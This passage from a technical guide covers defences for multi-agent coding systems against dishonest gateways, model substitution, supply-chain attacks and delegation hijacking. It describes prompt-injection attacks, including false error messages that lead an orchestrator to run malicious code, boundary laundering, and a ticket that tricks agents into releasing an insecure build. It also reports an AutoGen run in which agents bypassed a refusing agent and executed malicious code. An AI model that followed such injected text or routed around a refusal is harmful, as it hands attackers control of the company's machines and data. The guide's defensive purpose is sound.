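One malicious paid service is too few to compare the two markets, but it shows that paying doesn't guarantee honesty. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise services, so its percentages don't apply to OpenRouter or to a company's self-hosted gateway. The figures for stolen credentials are probably too low even for this sample, because a service that copied a key without using it would have gone undetected.

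Two of the free services would have passed most tests. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A company can't rule out such conditions by testing, so it needs some other reason to trust a gateway's operator, such as an enforceable contract.

A benign gateway can also send traffic through an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues set up relay servers with deliberately weak security, and other people's services began to use them. These servers handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without approval, so a simple change to a tool call could have taken over the session. The researchers also leaked an OpenAI key where operators of such services meet. Strangers ran 100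 million tokens through it, which exposed the contents of more than seven Codex sessions.

### Defences against a dishonest gateway

Liu and colleagues tested three defences a company can install on its own machines. The first was a gate that blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Crosley reports that the gate blocked all 1,000 malicious commands in a synthetic test and 1% of the harmless ones. But an attacker who knew about the gate could always get past it, for example by putting the malicious file on a listed domain.

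The second defence scored each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89% of simple attacks but only half of those that swapped one package name for another, and it flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the simple attacks and almost none of the package swaps. The third defence logged every request and answer. A log can't stop an attack, but it lets a company work out afterwards which sessions passed through a bad gateway.

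The gate is the most useful of the three, provided it fails closed. In Claude Code, a company would write it as a hook, a script that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that if the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues with its normal permission checks. A session that approves commands automatically would then run the command.

Stronger protection needs new mechanisms at the provider or the gateway. Liu and colleagues want providers to sign their responses so that an agent can check that a tool call is the one the provider sent, but they found no major provider that does this. Signatures also wouldn't stop a gateway from copying secrets out of requests.

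*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a gateway called Aegis that prevents tampering and copying. It handles the text of requests inside an *enclave*, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program in the enclave and signs it, which is called *attestation*. The agent's machine sends its request only if the hash matches that of an audited program. The trusted code is 851 lines long and adds about 6 milliseconds to each request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and choose which provider account to use. The design also assumes the provider is honest.

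### Model substitution

A provider can save money by running a cheaper model than the one a customer pays for. It might use an older version, a smaller model or a *quantised* copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The customer's allowlist can't detect this because it checks only the model's name.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited resellers that offer well-known models without disclosing where their access comes from. They found 187 research papers that used 17 such services, and tested three of the services with eight models each. A *fingerprinting* program sent each model a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, it identified a different model from the one on sale. For instance, two resellers' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

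Fingerprinting can be wrong, so the researchers also tried it on services whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce about one mismatch, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real. But cost-cutting can't explain all of them, because in four cases the program identified a newer or larger model than the one on sale.

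A service can also pass the fingerprint test and still give much worse answers. The program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but through them the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The audit couldn't establish why. A single benchmark can miss a substituted model too. One reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, which scores almost as well as the real GPT-4o mini on a set of science questions (43% against 45%) but much worse on competition maths (3% against 14%).

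### Comparing answers

Model equality testing, one of the best-known statistical methods, compares a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and averages this over many pairs:

**difference = (matches within the service's answers) + (matches within the trusted answers) − 2 × (matches between the two)**

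Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a trusted answer and a service answer also match at 12, the difference is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, which is what the same model would produce. If they match at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

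Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a dishonest provider can defeat this test by using a substitute model for only some answers. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy of the model, the test did no better than chance. Honest providers can also fail it because they use different software and settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems by scoring each answer separately. It uses a local copy of the model to measure how surprising the answer is:

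**score = (surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation**

An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together. The method corrects for this by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

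The researchers tried this on 26 apparently honest services. Each test used 200 requests and cost less than $0.16. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any service. When they replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It did worst with the previous release of the same model, served by the model's own developer under default settings, where it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A company that ran the test weekly could get three or four false alarms a year from one honest service, so it should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

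*API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, so it works only for open models. All such tests are also vulnerable to a provider that prepares for them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can cheaply tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. A company can make its test prompts harder to recognise by taking them from its own past work.

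### Log probabilities and attestation

Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which reveal much more about the model than the chosen token does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and compared the average log probabilities from day to day. Hourly tests would cost about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

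They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. The method can't distinguish a change to the model from a change to only the provider's hardware or software, and none of the providers they asked explained what had happened. It also can't detect a service that has used the wrong model from the beginning. To detect that, a tester has to compare the values with those from a trusted copy, but Cai and colleagues found that the values vary between machines even for the same model.

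Many services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, and Anthropic's API didn't offer them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the answers, then keeps sending those prompts. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

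Attestation could settle the question if the provider ran the model itself in an enclave. The customer would then check a signed hash that covers the model's weights as well as the software. Cai and colleagues measured how much an enclave slows an Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the chip produced 3% fewer tokens per second, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and needs a reliable source for the correct hash.

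The main obstacle is that providers don't offer it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon Bedrock lets customers of its model API check an enclave, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such feature. The example company therefore can't prove that Bedrock runs Opus 5. It can compare Bedrock's answers with those from Anthropic's API, which might reveal a crude substitution, but otherwise it relies on its contract with Amazon.

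### Attacks on the gateway's software

A company that runs its own gateway avoids relying on an outside operator but still has to trust the software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the example company's gateway software, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the project used when building its releases. Crosley adds that the attackers had stolen a token for publishing packages.

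The malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, stole cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* that the code could also spread through Kubernetes clusters. People discovered the attack quickly because the malware had a bug. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), it kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed.

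The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives times three hours apart. Warnings were also hard to follow that day because someone using the project owner's account closed the public report of the problem, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the account.

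Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image bundled the gateway with fixed versions of its components. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM reports that it found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions.

Ordinary bugs can expose the same secrets. Crosley describes a flaw, CVE-2026-84377, that let anyone with a valid LiteLLM key make the gateway send its provider credentials to a server of their choice. LiteLLM had a deny list of request parameters to prevent this, but the list was incomplete, as deny lists often are, and the software didn't check for parameters nested inside other fields. At the example company, anyone who obtained the reader's key could have used the flaw to steal the credentials that serve all four agents.

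### Approving providers and protecting the gateway

An approval should cover a model and an upstream provider together. Separate lists of three models and two providers permit six pairs, including any that nobody has tested. Pairs differ most for open models, which anyone can host. *API-TAIL* found 21 services offering Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter, and a company that lists only the model's name accepts all of them. Four of the 21 ran a heavily compressed copy, added their own instructions to prompts or ignored the temperature that the customer asked for.

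The example company records its decisions like this:

| Model | Upstream provider | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | Amazon Bedrock | Approved for the agents on the company's list |
| The same three models | Anthropic's API | Approved only for comparison tests, from a separate account |
| Any model | A provider that an aggregator picks | Refused |

The gateway's settings should specify the approved provider for each model and disable automatic switching to any other provider. Each approval should record who operates the service, whether it passes requests to anyone else, and how long each party keeps the data.

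The company should use different provider keys for testing and production, and set a spending limit on each, to limit the damage if one leaks. The gateway should run on a machine that holds no other secrets. The March malware collected whatever credentials it could find, so on a shared server it might also have taken the web shop's keys.

The company should pin the exact version of the gateway and all its components, and check each download against a published hash. Pinning would have blocked the malicious releases in March, but it also leaves known flaws in place until somebody updates. A short delay before installing new releases, such as a week, is a reasonable compromise. The malicious versions were available for a few hours at most, so a week's delay would have avoided them. LiteLLM released the first fixes for the credential flaw on 9 August and publicly described the flaw on 26 August,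 so a company that waited a week could still have installed a fix ten days earlier. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait the full week.

### When to connect directly

For the most sensitive work, a company can have the agent call the provider directly, without a gateway. No intermediary can then read the prompts or change the tool calls, although the provider still sees everything.

The company gives up much convenience in return. Each program needs its own provider credential, which somebody has to issue, store and replace. If the provider is down, there is no gateway to send requests to another provider. Requests no longer appear in one central log, so investigators have to combine the provider's records with those from the agents' machines. The gateway's model lists no longer apply either.

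The company therefore keeps its four agents on its self-hosted gateway. It makes an exception for an occasional job that analyses customer complaints containing medical details. That job runs on its own machine, with an AWS role that permits only Opus 5 and a firewall rule that lets it reach Bedrock. The launcher records when the job ran and which model it requested, but does not log the text of the complaints.

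## Restricting which workers an agent may start

The example company's gateway controls which model each worker uses, but it doesn't check whether the worker should have started. The orchestrator decides whether to start a worker, partly from the reader's reports, which summarise text that strangers wrote.

Suppose a ticket claims that its attached log won't open until build 209, the insecure old build, is released. The reader reports this as an obstacle. To get past it, the orchestrator starts a deployer and tells it to release build 209. The deployer normally takes orders from the orchestrator, and it carries this one out. The stranger who wrote the ticket never had access to the deployer, and no agent used a tool outside its list.

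### Hijacking by false error message

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports tests of such attacks on three open-source frameworks. The researchers placed a false error message in a file or web page to make it appear that the content could be viewed only by running it as a program. The agent that opened the file passed the message on, and the orchestrator told a code-running agent to run the file, which gave the attacker control of the machine.

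Agents work on data, while the orchestrator uses metadata, such as status reports and errors, to decide what happens next. In this attack, the false error arrives as data, but the orchestrator treats it as metadata and acts on it.

The table shows how often the malicious program ran when a web page first led the agents to download it. Each figure covers ten runs of each combination of three error messages and two wordings of the user's request.

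| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

(The paper reports averages of 45% to 64%, which don't match these figures. It appears to have swapped the AutoGen averages with those from another test.)

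A model's resistance to simpler attacks gave little protection. When users directly asked for the malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Earlier prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs. One agent's refusal didn't protect the group either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, and the code-running agent executed it despite a comment in the code warning against doing so.

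Those models date from 2024, and some newer ones resist much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 prompt injection tests per model on groups of agents without special defences. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The researchers caution against overinterpreting the GPT-5.5 result, because their attacks didn't adapt to the model. Adaptive attacks in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model tested.

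Commercial products can have the same weakness. The security company AppOmni describes how researcher Aaron Costello got a harmless-looking agent in ServiceNow's Now Assist to recruit more powerful agents for a malicious task. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug" but expected behaviour under certain default settings, which let agents discover and recruit each other. AppOmni recommends supervising execution, turning off settings that let agents act without approval, and separating agents by duty. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents, classes the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

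### The delegation graph

A company can write its delegation rules as a directed graph. Each kind of agent is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A may start B:

**may start(A, B)** = yes if the graph has an arrow from A to B, and no in every other case.

Coding agents don't come with such a graph. *What makes prompts a graph* (2026) points out that a coding agent's orchestrating model decides at each turn which worker runs, so the possible flows aren't listed beforehand. The company has to define the graph itself and enforce it with software outside the model.

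The example company's graph has three arrows, from the orchestrator to the reader, the coder and the deployer. The four kinds of agent form 16 ordered pairs, including pairs of the same kind, so the graph forbids 13. To enforce this, the company's launcher identifies the session that sent each request and refuses the request if the graph has no arrow for that pair.

A ticket might contain an instruction for the reader to start a deployer itself. Even if the reader follows it, the graph has no arrow from the reader to the deployer, so the launcher refuses the request and logs it. The log entry is useful evidence, because a reader has no normal reason to ask for a deployer.

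The graph does not block the ticket about the locked log. The reader only returns a report, which needs no arrow, and the orchestrator then starts a deployer, which the graph permits. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes such attacks as cases where "locally plausible steps compose into a globally unsafe outcome". It proposes marking messages, tasks and tool events that untrusted text has influenced, and tracking those marks from agent to agent.

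The company could also delete the arrow to the deployer and have a person start every release. That would stop this hijack completely and would be little inconvenience for a company that releases once a week.

### Fixing the sequence in advance

The graph defines which workers each agent may start, but not their order or which ones a task needs. The orchestrator's three arrows allow 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 different sequences of up to three workers. If software chooses one of these sequences based on the employee's request before any agent reads a ticket, nothing in the ticket can add a worker to the sequence.

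Calling agents in a preset order doesn't stop the attack by itself. AutoGen has a fixed-order mode, and the false error messages still worked there in 60% to 100% of runs. The code-running agent got a turn whether or not the task needed it, and the agents could see part of each other's history. A safe sequence therefore has to leave out unnecessary workers, and each worker's instructions must contain no text from untrusted sources.

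Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a design that does both. It extends CaMeL, an earlier defence for single agents. In CaMeL, a planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program that calls them. A second model, which can't use sensitive tools, processes the untrusted text. Hostile text can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step.

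Putting CaMeL in every agent did not stop every attack. In one test, a user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs as they did without the attack, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the data.

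Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. Like the locked-log ticket, the attack used only permitted delegation.

They also prove that the gap is general. If one agent in a group has a tool that returns untrusted text, and agents can use a tool's output in later calls, some user request will put untrusted text into an agent's instructions. This holds even for a parent with a single worker, since the parent can call the worker twice and include the first answer in the second instruction.

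Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every call to a worker into an instruction and a set of named values. The worker's planning model receives the instruction but not the values. The software that runs the programs rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so database text can reach the worker only as a value.

Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The two defences differ by about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering. That is weak evidence by itself that multi-CaMeL is better, but the argument from the design supports the same conclusion.

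Adding CaMeL's security restrictions to each agent lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Most failures happened because an agent committed to a plan too early, for example when a tool's result showed that the task needed another step.

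Hostile text can still influence which option is taken when a plan contains a choice. If the plan is to start a deployer whenever a ticket reports an outage, anyone who can file a ticket can start a deployer by reporting one. The researchers' software also misses some indirect dependencies, such as a value that depends on which branch the program took, so it doesn't fully provide the design's guarantee.

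The example company doesn't need CaMeL to use the main idea. Its launcher offers employees three kinds of task:

| What the employee selects | Permitted sequence |
|---|---|
| Summarise a ticket | Reader |
| Fix a bug | Reader, coder |
| Fix a bug and release the fix | Reader, coder, deployer |

The employee makes the selection in a form, and the launcher refuses any worker outside the sequence. The locked-log ticket therefore can't start a deployer if the employee asked for a summary or a fix. If the employee asked for a release, a deployer will start anyway, and the ticket could still influence its instructions. To prevent this, once a developer has approved the code, the launcher writes the instructions from a template and takes the build number from the build system.

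The coder sometimes needs more information from the ticket, so the company lets the reader and coder alternate up to three times. This is fairly safe because neither can release anything. Once the deployer starts, any further work requires a new request from an employee.

### Worker lists in OpenClaw and Claude Code

According to OpenClaw's *Thread-bound sub-agent sessions*, administrators can give each agent an `allowAgents` list of the configured agents it may start. By default, an agent may start only itself. An entry of `*` permits every configured agent, including those added later, so it has the same drawback as a model list that admits future models. OpenClaw refuses requests for a deleted agent even if its name is still on a list.

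A call can also leave out the target. Administrators can block such calls with `requireAgentId`, which is off by default. Another rule prevents a sandboxed agent from starting a worker outside the sandbox. Without that rule, an agent with no access to the machine's files could start a worker that has it.

In Claude Code, an administrator can block a worker type by adding an entry such as `Agent(Explore)` to the deny rules, or block all delegation through the `Agent` tool by denying the tool itself. An orchestrator's definition can also set an allowlist. If it lists the tool as `Agent(reader, coder)`, Claude Code refuses to start any other type.

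The allowlist works only for an agent that runs the main session, started with the `--agent` flag. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores the names inside the parentheses in a worker's definition. A worker that lists `Agent(reader)` can therefore start other types, including a deployer, unless a deny rule blocks them. A worker's definition has to leave out the `Agent` tool to prevent the worker from delegating.

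A worker with the `SendMessage` tool can resume a finished agent without using the `Agent` tool. For example, a reader could resume a finished deployer even though the design doesn't let it start one. Where messaging between sessions is on, the tool can also reach other sessions. The example company therefore withholds it from all three workers. It also denies the `Agent` tool everywhere, which leaves the launcher as the normal way to start a worker. The coder could still try to start Claude Code from its test runner, so the machine itself has to prevent that.

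Both products are designed to limit the authority of a worker's report. OpenClaw treats the report as evidence for the parent agent, not as an instruction from the user. Claude Code adds a header stating that nothing in the report carries the user's authority. It also scans the report and flags text that imitates its own system messages or mentions certain permission settings. A plausible error message in plain English would usually contain neither, so the scan would not flag it. Anthropic says the scan doesn't judge whether text is malicious and doesn't replace restrictions on what a worker can reach.

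### Limits on depth and number

Even a harmless worker can start too many others. If every agent may start *b* workers, and workers may nest to a depth of *d* below the main agent, the number of workers is:

**total = b + b² + … + bᵈ**

With five children per agent and a depth of two, that gives 5 + 25 = 30. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives defaults of five active children and a depth of five, with a maximum of 20 children at the same depth:

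| Children per agent | Depth | Workers below the main agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 (OpenClaw's defaults) | 3,905 |
| 20 | 5 (OpenClaw's maximum) | 3,368,420 |

The defaults used to be stricter. According to an older edition of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, workers couldn't start other workers unless an administrator raised the depth limit from one to two. After updating, a company that relied on the old default could have five layers of agents without having changed a setting.

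These totals don't reflect OpenClaw's separate concurrency limit, which by default lets eight workers run at once. If each worker took 15 minutes, 3,905 workers would need about five days, and 3,368,420 would need about 12 years. The concurrency limit gives people time to notice a runaway task, but it doesn't cap the final bill. The limit on children doesn't cap it either, because it counts only active children, so an agent can replace each worker that finishes.

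Claude Code allows three layers of workers by default. Administrators can change this with `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH`, and a value of 1 turns nesting off. Since a repository's settings file can set environment variables, the value belongs in managed settings. Claude Code does not start another worker while 20 are running, but resumed workers can push the number past 20, and sessions in its "ultracode" mode are exempt from this limit. Claude Code does not cap the total number of workers started during a session.

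Muruaga treats delegation depth as part of a budget that infrastructure sets when the session starts. The budget can only shrink as agents delegate, so an orchestrator with a depth of one starts workers with a depth of zero, which can't start any workers themselves. OpenClaw's rule is looser because raising the configured depth also lets running sessions delegate further.

The example company needs only one layer. Its launcher also stops after ten workers per request, which is enough for the longest permitted sequence of three readers, three coders and a deployer.

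### Who can define a worker type

All these lists identify workers by name. An arrow to "reader" is only as safe as the file that defines the reader, so the company also has to control who can write that file. Claude Code looks for definitions in five places, and if two have the same name, it uses the one with the higher rank:

| Rank | Location | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managed settings | Administrators |
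| 2 | `--agents` flag | Whoever starts the session |
| 3 | Project folder | Anyone who can change the repository, including the coder |
| 4 | User's own folder | The user, and agents with access to the folder |
| 5 | Plugin | The plugin's author |

A project's worker definition overrides a user's own definition of the same name. If a developer has a cautious personal worker called `reviewer` and clones a repository that defines another `reviewer`, Claude Code uses the repository's version inside that project. When several nested project folders define the same name, Claude Code uses the definition closest to the working directory. If two files in the same folder tree share a name, the choice depends on the order in which the file system returns them, so different machines could use different workers.

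Managed definitions avoid these problems as long as they load. But if a managed file has a formatting error, Claude Code skips the file without reporting it in the session. A repository file with the same name could then take its place, and the launcher would start that worker as the deployer. Administrators can check for such errors with `claude plugin validate`, but the command doesn't flag a file whose name is missing. So the example company also starts each worker once after every change and checks that it loaded the managed definition.

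Plugins are packages of extensions that often come from outside the company. Claude Code ignores three fields in a plugin's worker definitions, which Anthropic says is "for security reasons". The `hooks` field can run scripts, `mcpServers` can connect the worker to external tool servers, and `permissionMode` can reduce the number of actions that need approval. Anthropic doesn't elaborate, but someone could easily hide any of these in a file that appears only to describe a worker.

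The restriction covers only fields in a plugin's worker definition. The plugin can still include hooks and tool servers in separate files, and these apply whenever the plugin is on, even if nobody starts its worker. Copying the worker definition into the project or user folder makes the ignored fields work again. In a project folder, Claude Code runs the hooks and connects the tool servers only after the user has trusted that folder. A user who has already trusted it may not get another warning, so somebody should read all three fields before copying the file.

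## Scoping what each worker may do

The example company's launcher controls whether a coder may start, but not what the coder does afterwards. The coder has five tools, and a list that only names the allowed tools permits every use of each one, so the coder could rewrite the release scripts as well as the shopping cart.

### What a scope contains

Suppose a ticket reports that the shop's cart applies a discount twice. To fix this, the coder might get the following scope, which expires after an hour:

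| Action | Resource | Limit on arguments | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Shop repository | None | No limit |
| Search the code | Shop repository | None | No limit |
| Edit a file | `checkout` folder | No release scripts | 40 |
| Run the tests | Sandbox without network access | Only the shop's test suite | 20 |
| Open a merge request (a proposed change that a developer reviews) | Shop repository | Only from the coder's own branch | 1 |

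The expiry time stops a worker that was left running from acting on a task that ended hours ago, and the limits on the number of uses stop a malfunctioning one from opening fifty merge requests. Limits on arguments take the most work because they differ for every tool, which makes them tempting to leave out.

Muruaga's system checks the type of each action, its target and what the agent did earlier, but leaves the other arguments to other software. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions hidden in tool output, it stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. But it let through 60.4% of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm, because each of those needed only one permitted action with harmful arguments.

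The coder's test runner could get around these limits, because the code it runs can change files without using the edit tool. The sandbox therefore has to enforce the same limits, for example by making everything outside the `checkout` folder read-only. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that translates each scope into rules on files, programs and network connections, which the operating system enforces.

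### The attenuation rule

When an agent starts a worker, three limits apply to the worker's scope:

**scope(worker) ⊆ authority(parent) ∩ limit(worker type) ∩ needs(task)**

The symbol ⊆ means the scope may contain only permissions in the set on the right-hand side. The first limit stops an agent from granting authority it doesn't have. The second stops a parent with broad permissions from letting a worker meant only to read also deploy. The third removes any permission the task doesn't require.

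The parent's authority here means what it may pass on, which can differ from what it may do itself. The orchestrator's only tool is for requesting workers from the launcher. If it could pass on only its own tools, its workers could do nothing except request more workers. The company therefore attaches the authority to the employee's request. When an employee selects "Fix a bug", the launcher creates a grant for that request, and the orchestrator can pass on parts of the grant but cannot use them itself.

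For the discount bug, the calculation looks like this:

| | Employee's request | Coder's type limit | Task's needs | Coder's scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files to edit | Shop repository | Shop and payments repositories, except release scripts | `checkout` folder and payments repository | `checkout` folder, except release scripts |
| Test runs | 100 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Merge requests | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
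| Time | 4 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |

After 20 minutes, the coder sends a request to edit `checkout/cart.py`. The action, the folder and the time are all within its scope, so the company's tool server makes the change.

The coder then asks to edit `refunds.py` in the payments repository. The ticket, written by a stranger, had claimed that the fault came from there, and the orchestrator had copied the claim into the task's needs. The coder's type limit permits the edit, but the tool server refuses it because the employee's request covers only the shop. The ticket therefore influenced what the orchestrator asked for without expanding the coder's permissions.

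Numbers combine by taking the smallest, while prohibitions accumulate. Muruaga writes a scope as permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D and forbidden combinations of actions X, and combines two scopes like this:

**(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

For limits on the number of uses, the launcher should also subtract each worker's allowance from the request's when it starts the worker, because comparing each worker with its parent doesn't restrict the workers' total. If the request allows three merge requests and the orchestrator starts four coders with one each, every coder passes the comparison, but their combined allowance exceeds the limit.

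### Permission lists on a server

The simplest way to enforce a scope is to keep it on the server that runs the tools. The worker proves its identity, and the server looks up the worker's permissions. The worker can't alter them, and an administrator can change them at any time.

OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* describes eight levels of tool lists. Some cover the whole installation, and others cover a model provider, an agent, a sandbox or workers in general. Each level can remove tools, but none can restore a tool that an earlier level denied. If an allowlist leaves an agent with no tools, OpenClaw stops before it calls the model. An agent's own tool profile and its own list of sandbox tools are exceptions to the narrowing rule, because they replace the general versions. An administrator who tightens either general version therefore has to separately check any agent that has its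 own.

The lists restrict workers only as far as someone has configured them. According to its May 2026 documentation, OpenClaw gave workers every tool by default except those for managing sessions and the system.

Changing a list may also have no effect on workers that are already running. OpenClaw can restrict tools according to who sent the message that began a task. Each worker keeps a copy of the sender's permissions from when the worker started. OpenClaw warns that later changes to those permissions don't affect a running worker, although changes to the other lists do.

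*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) records which permission grants were derived from which, so revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. Each grant names its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may pass it on. In one test, the researchers cancelled an orchestrator's task and had its worker try to send the result anyway. In all five workflows tested, an ordinary list of permitted destinations allowed this and DelegateGuard refused it.

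### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Many tools run on another company's server, which has no record of the example company's workers. The usual solution is OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them. The program receives an access token with one or more scopes, which are short strings such as `files:read`.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers, uses OAuth for authorisation. The 28 July revision of its *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules. The tool server specifies which scopes a request needs. The agent's program then sends the user to an authorisation server, which prompts them for consent and issues a token for that tool server only. Tool servers must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a token for the calendar can't open the code repository.

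Authorisation is optional under the protocol, and its rules for authorisation aren't meant for tool servers that communicate with the agent through standard input and output, which usually run on the same machine. These servers take their credentials from their environment, so a worker may get whatever access the developer's own key has.

An OAuth scope can easily express "may write files". A server can also define narrower scopes, such as `checkout:write`, and require different scopes for different arguments. But each server has to invent its own scope strings, and the protocol has no standard way to ask for permission for just one merge request from one branch. The July revision also doesn't standardise other things that *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) lists as missing from the previous revision: the purpose of a call, where its arguments came from, which steps must come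 first and which permissions an agent must not combine.

Authority under the protocol also tends to grow. If a token lacks a scope, the server refuses the call and returns the name of the missing scope. The agent's program then requests a new token with the old scopes plus the missing one. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, explains that long tasks may need more privileges as new information appears. This makes sense for a single assistant working for one person. But if several workers share a token, each gains every scope that any of them has needed.

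A scope the user granted earlier may also be out of date. WorkOS, which sells login and authorisation software, describes an agent that tries to delete a production database three hours after its user granted the necessary scope. The token is still valid and the server has no standard way to require a person's confirmation first, so the deletion goes ahead.

When one agent passes work to another, OAuth's token exchange can replace the first agent's token with one for the second. The new token can record everyone who has acted so far and limit who may act for whom. Muruaga points out that the exchange doesn't calculate a narrower scope at each step, so the company has to do that itself.

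These gaps may not require a new protocol. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, applies existing identity and authorisation standards to agents and suggests extending them where they fall short.

### Tokens that holders can only narrow

With OAuth, an agent normally needs the authorisation server to issue a narrower token. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting anybody. They use HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can calculate the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

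First, the server creates a token with an identifier and signs it with a secret key:

**s₀ = HMAC(server's key, identifier)**

An orchestrator that holds this token can add a restriction, called a caveat, using the current signature as the key:

**s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the checkout folder")**

The orchestrator gives the coder the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. The coder can add another caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the first, because a valid signature without that caveat requires s₀. When the coder uses the token, the server recalculates the signatures from its own key and checks every caveat.

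Macaroons have two limitations that matter for agents. Anyone who copies a basic macaroon can use it. And although a macaroon can include a one-use limit, it can't record how often someone has presented it.

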